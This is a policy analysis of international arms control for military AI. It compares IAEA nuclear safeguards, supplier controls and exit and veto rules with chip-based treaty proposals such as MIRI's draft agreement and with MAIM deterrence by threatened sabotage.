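### How the IAEA checks a declaration

The IAEA's ordinary safeguards work like an audit.

1. **Declaration.** The state reports all its nuclear material and the design of each facility that handles it.
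2. **National accounts.** A domestic authority tracks the material, and operators record every transfer.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the records with what they count, weigh and measure. Seals and cameras watch the material between visits.
4. **Evaluation.** The agency looks for losses large enough for a bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to notice the loss of such material within one month if it is ready for use in a weapon, and within three if it is still in spent fuel.
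5. **Report.** If the state can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's director general tells its 35-member board.

Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA checks whether a declaration is both correct and complete. North Korea's 1992 declaration was incorrect. The country reported extracting about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more than once. Iraq's declaration was incomplete because its scientists were working with equipment and material that it had never declared.

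After Iraq was found to have hidden a nuclear weapons program, the IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can accept on top of their ordinary safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and its factories for items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to check for traces of undeclared work. The host can cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. More than 140 states have a protocol in force. Iran applied one for a few years after 2003 and again from 2016 to 2021.

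An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed Iran's main secret enrichment site in 2002, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following year. The agency deserves much of the credit for working out what Iran had done there, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes too far in crediting its inspection system with uncovering the country's secret enrichment facilities. The case is weaker evidence that inspectors can find a hidden programme unaided.

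An AI agency could check whether a state's declaration of its data centres was correct and complete. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, then use electricity records, customs data and informants to look for undeclared ones. Weapons would be much harder to check, and inspectors might not be able to establish even that a declaration was correct.

AI inspectors would also need more skill than their nuclear counterparts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that an inspector can verify physical material without being as capable as the people under inspection, but needs comparable ability to judge an AI system's capabilities. A technician can measure how enriched a uranium sample is without knowing how to build a bomb, while an inspector may need to know as much about a targeting program as its developers do to find out what it can do.

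Supporters reply that the IAEA also started small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and suggests that an AI agency's powers could grow in the same way. But the IAEA's powers grew mainly over states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to open to inspectors, and in nearly seventy years the agency has never inspected their weapons programmes. An AI agency would need that kind of access to examine Chinese and American military AI.

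### Nuclear suppliers and the Security Council

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China, Russia and the United States. Its guidelines list items that members should sell only under safeguards. Since 1992 most buyers have had to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, not just what they import. Members also tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that a rival firm doesn't make it instead.

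The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding. In 2008 the group exempted India from their main condition after American lobbying, although India had never joined the NPT. The smuggling network that supplied Libya got around the group's controls by ordering centrifuge parts from a workshop in Malaysia. Supplier controls can make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but they work best when the exporters share a goal. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading, even at the height of their arms race.

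If a state violates its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can suspend assistance and demand the return of anything the agency supplied. It also reports the violation to the Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran within a year of such a report, but did nothing when the board reported Syria in 2011 for secretly building a reactor.

The IAEA relies on its members' consent and can't enforce its findings alone, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that any "IAEA for AI" would have the same limitation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that enforcement is hardest when relations between the major powers are tense. States are also most likely to build forbidden weapons at those times.

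### Whether chips can play the part of fissile material

The nuclear regime concentrates on plutonium and highly enriched uranium because they are the hardest ingredients of a bomb to obtain. Advanced chips look like a reasonable equivalent focus for a treaty on military AI. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of them, one Taiwanese company makes most of the supply, and one Dutch company sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

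*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, shows how a chip-based regime might work. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. They would update their registers every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Even at full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a state could do little with the clusters it was allowed to keep unmonitored.

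The difficulty is that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, to a third of the previous year's level according to an estimate cited in the draft. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about a week. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. MIRI would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware and monitor the researchers, whereas the NPT placed no such restrictions on physics research.

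Unlike a bomb, which has to contain its fissile material, a drone doesn't contain the chips that trained its software. It can run on a much cheaper chip, and a state can train the model on chips abroad without taking delivery of them, as it would have to with uranium. The American government's controls of November 2026 therefore cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne.

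Suppliers also face a more political problem. The countries that dominate the chip industry are mostly American allies, and China is the main target of their restrictions. AsiaOne reports China's position that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. A suppliers' group that included China would look less like a blockade, but its members would have to agree on what to sell to China.

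The United States could offer better chips in return for inspections, much as the NPT offers reactors. But the American government also wants to keep its lead, and selling those chips would reduce it. China may also be losing interest in American chips. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China is developing its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is right, chips still give Washington some leverage, though it will shrink as Chinese chipmakers catch up.

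As with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, this kind of leverage would work best on smaller countries, which have no chip industry of their own, but those countries are not leading the arms race.

### Companies and copies

Governments own or license nearly everything important in nuclear energy, so they can account for it to the IAEA. But private companies develop the leading AI models and sell some of them to armed forces, so a government that signed an AI treaty would need laws to make those companies comply. MIRI's draft agreement would require each member to create or empower an agency that penalises forbidden research, and cites the 1998 US law that applied the chemical weapons ban to private firms. That law is a mixed precedent because it also lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

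An inspectorate would need a point of contact in each government, which China may find easier to provide than the United States. AsiaOne reports that China's foreign ministry already handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington responsibility is spread across several bodies. The American government would first have to decide who would fill that role.

Perry World House thinks private involvement also helps, because commercial standards and testing practices are partly public and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. This argument works well for the models that armies buy. It works less well once an army has retrained a model on secret data and connected it to its weapons, since the published tests describe a different system.

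Copying is a more basic problem. Baker and colleagues explain that when the IAEA can't settle an ambiguous finding, it often makes the facility count its whole inventory again. This is slow and expensive, but it usually produces an answer. Inspectors couldn't do the same for a trained model, because nobody can count its copies. Penalties that require a state to return what it received would also have little effect on software, because nobody could tell whether the state had kept a copy.

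### Five proposals

Proposals for an institution or agreement differ mainly in what they would limit. The table fills some gaps with terms from the closest existing treaties.

| Proposal | Members | Duties | Verification | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agency modelled on the IAEA | Any state | Follow common safety rules and declare large AI projects | Inspections, starting with a narrow set of sites | Not settled |
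| MIRI's draft agreement | Any state, with the United States and China in charge | Cap training, register chips, restrict research | Chip monitoring, interviews, whistleblowers, inspections of suspected sites | 12 months' notice, and surrender or destruction of large chip clusters |
| CCW protocol on autonomous weapons | CCW members that accept it | Ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest | Probably national reports; the CCW has no inspectors | One year's notice, but not during a war |
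| Treaty outside the CCW | Any willing states | Probably a stricter ban | Reports and requests for clarification, as with landmines | Six months' notice on the landmine model |
| US–China limit on AI in nuclear command | Two states, perhaps later all nuclear powers | Keep AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking command systems | Little beyond statements and a hotline | None needed for a declaration; three to six months in past treaties |

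Academics, companies and political leaders, including the UN Secretary-General, proposed an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. Critics object that governments disagree about the risk, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers the last objection well, noting that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting non-compliance. But these proposals mainly cover advanced civilian AI. Unless member states gave such an agency access to their military networks, it could report that they were all complying while they raced to build autonomous weapons.

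MIRI's draft covers armies because its limits apply to every organisation in a member's territory. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both aim to prevent superintelligence, so they would leave much military AI unrestricted, such as the small models in drones. MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist and suggests starting with declarations and exchanging information.

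A CCW protocol would deal with autonomous weapons directly. However, the CCW can hold meetings and collect reports but can't inspect anything, and either Russia or the United States could block the protocol. These limits are the main reason to consider negotiating outside the CCW. Shortly before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

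The landmine convention shows how fast willing states can move. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 1996 to restrict mines without banning them. Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban that October, and 122 states signed one 14 months later. China, Russia and the United States stayed out. The United States laid almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after 1991, which may be partly due to the stigma against them, but it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence what the great powers are willing to do in public, but it would not give any of them a reason to believe that the others were holding back.

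In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, the American researcher Melanie Sisson and the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang make the narrowest proposal, a set of rules for their two countries. As AsiaOne summarises them, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. Jiang would also forbid AI to decide independently on nuclear use. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that neither government can use the phrase to justify its existing practices. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

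Sisson and Jiang's work fits an older argument for optimism. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that organised communities of experts can prepare the way for arms control. Sisson and Jiang belong to a dialogue that has met since 2019 and helps inform official talks. In seven years, it has produced a clearer agenda but not yet any limits.

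Maas was also hopeful that institutions could use shared norms to slow proliferation. But he expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems produce even when everyone follows the rules, so he considered assurances of human control largely inadequate. This is a serious problem for the nuclear proposal, because an officer could make every decision and still start a war if a program misidentified a flock of birds as missiles.

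Nuclear-armed states could reduce some of the risk without a treaty. NTI's *Three Strikes* recommends "fail-safe reviews", in which a nuclear-armed state examines its own systems for ways an accident or mistake could lead to nuclear use. Each government could extend its review to AI and tell the others that it had done so. The other governments couldn't verify the result, but a government has little reason to fake a review that protects it from its own weapons.

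*Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. None of the five proposals does well on both desirability and feasibility. Great powers want a limit on AI in nuclear command but can hardly verify compliance. They could verify chip controls, but these would require them to give up far more.

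### Making exit costly

A long notice period for withdrawal helps only against a government that waits for it to expire. Negotiators could supplement it in several ways, but all of them would also make the treaty less attractive to sign.

Multilateral institutions could keep inspectors in place after a state leaves a treaty on military AI. Goldschmidt, a former IAEA official, proposed that the Security Council decide in advance that a state found to have violated its nuclear safeguards could not escape inspection by withdrawing from the NPT. The Council has not gone that far, but in 2009 it affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for its earlier violations, and it encouraged nuclear exporters to require continued safeguards as a condition of sale. Separating the inspectorate from the treaty would help a little. When North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, it remained bound by its safeguards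 agreement because that was a separate contract. But it could still expel the inspectors, and did so in 2002.

The Council also encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had supplied. Chips are easier to take back than a used reactor, which is hard to ship because it is radioactive, and a supplier might not need to remove them if it could disable them. MIRI describes a mutual "killswitch" that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's large clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Members could also place their data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

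These devices might deter a state whose army depended on the chips, although the state would keep any model it had already copied. They would also let a rival cripple that army in a crisis. A government that won't let foreign inspectors see its targeting software is unlikely to let a foreign government switch that software off.

MIRI's own exit terms raise the same difficulty. A state could leave on the same grounds as under the NPT, but during its year of notice it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, leaving it weaker than when it gave notice. MIRI acknowledges that this goes beyond what it found in past treaties. A great power would either refuse to sign a treaty with such a clause or ignore the clause when it left.

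Automatic sanctions remove some of the discretion that lets a violator's friends protect it. An American law required sanctions on any newly nuclear-armed state that tested a weapon, and in May 1998 President Clinton imposed them on India and Pakistan within days of their tests. Farmers and exporters complained, and Congress began allowing exceptions within months. By late 2001 the United States had lifted most of the sanctions. Automatic sanctions can make a threat more believable before a violation, but they last only as long as the countries imposing them are willing to accept the economic losses.

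A treaty could also take effect only once certain powers have joined, so that neither China nor the United States would be bound while the other remained free. But any government on the list could then keep the whole treaty out of force by not joining, as is the case with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Negotiators could reduce that risk by listing only the two or three states whose absence would make the limits pointless and letting the rest join later.

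Trade restrictions are a gentler way to press states to join a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts its members' trade in certain chemicals with outsiders. American chemical companies would bear the cost of inspections under the convention, but they feared losing exports if the United States stayed out, so the industry lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved it days before the convention took effect in 1997. Few other treaties have offered a membership benefit that clearly helped to bring in a great power. AI companies might also lobby for a treaty if large markets bought only from member countries.

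### Vetoes and unequal bargains

Many of these measures require someone to decide that a state has broken the rules, and great powers usually make sure that no one can make that decision about them. MIRI's draft treaty has this flaw. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could order an inspection of a suspected site only if both agreed, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each country would also run its own intelligence efforts, which the other would be barred from obstructing, but neither could enter a building without the other's consent.

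The draft does let any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project act alone, taking "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and air strikes. The Council could later find an attack unjustified, but only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack. The accused state could therefore veto inspections but not attacks, when two nuclear powers trying to avoid a war should want the opposite.

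Negotiators can write voting rules that prevent a veto from blocking action. Under the "snapback" procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, once a participant complained, the Security Council had to vote to keep the sanctions suspended, so a veto could only bring them back. An AI treaty could likewise require a vote to stop an inspection instead of a vote to start one. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does this for short-notice inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council object, but no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. A government that can't block a decision can also still refuse to carry it out. Russia and China, for example, refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran.

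Institutions that give powerful states special rights also create resentment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at least promised its other members disarmament by the nuclear powers in return, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) observes that confidence in the treaty erodes when this bargain appears increasingly one-sided. NTI still considers the NPT largely successful, because the feared world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states never came about.

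MIRI's draft would ask more of the other members and offer them less. The United States and China could amend it for everyone by agreeing between themselves, and only members could own large AI clusters. India, which rejected the NPT for dividing the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, would probably see the same division here. MIRI argues that the agreement must reflect where power lies and that more vetoes would slow it down. This argument may be right about getting the two leaders to sign, but it is less convincing about keeping another hundred countries in the agreement for decades.

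Taiwan would complicate any regime based on chips, because it makes most of them and China would not accept it as a member. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging on this point, because IAEA inspectors visit Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement with the United States, even though Taiwan doesn't belong to the agency. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

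If great powers can block or ignore an institution, they might restrain each other with threats instead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a plan that Hendrycks published that March with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Its premise is that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage. The sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

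Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. This has an advantage over a treaty, because a state can't escape a rival's threat by giving notice of withdrawal. It also gives rivals a reason for restraint even if they don't trust each other. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be inclined toward sabotage anyway, so governments should make it more predictable.

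The critics mostly doubt that rivals would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing another country's progress is harder than the plan assumes. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the plan can succeed only if states can recognise a dangerous level of progress in time and an attack then prevents the AI they fear. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

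Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a dangerous attempt in 5 per cent of years. Intelligence agencies notice 80 per cent of these attempts but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a harmless project. If inspectors reduced false alarms to 1 per cent of those years, about 81 per cent of alarms would be real. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty, but the rival would have a strong reason to refuse inspectors, because they would be helping to choose targets.

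*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an online essay, goes further and claims that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by changing only its own. That is too strong in general, because whether an equilibrium exists depends on what each side expects to gain from winning and lose in a war. The essay's warning about miscalculation is more persuasive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the danger could grow if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

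Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are the closest real test. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran installed more. The air strikes of 2025 did far greater damage, but because of them the IAEA lost access to the bombed sites. Unlike China or the United States, Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

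Even if MAIM worked, it would apply only to projects that a rival considered a threat to its survival. It might delay a superintelligence being built in one enormous data centre, but no government would bomb another nuclear power to stop it installing a better targeting program, and copies of the program would survive the attack anyway.
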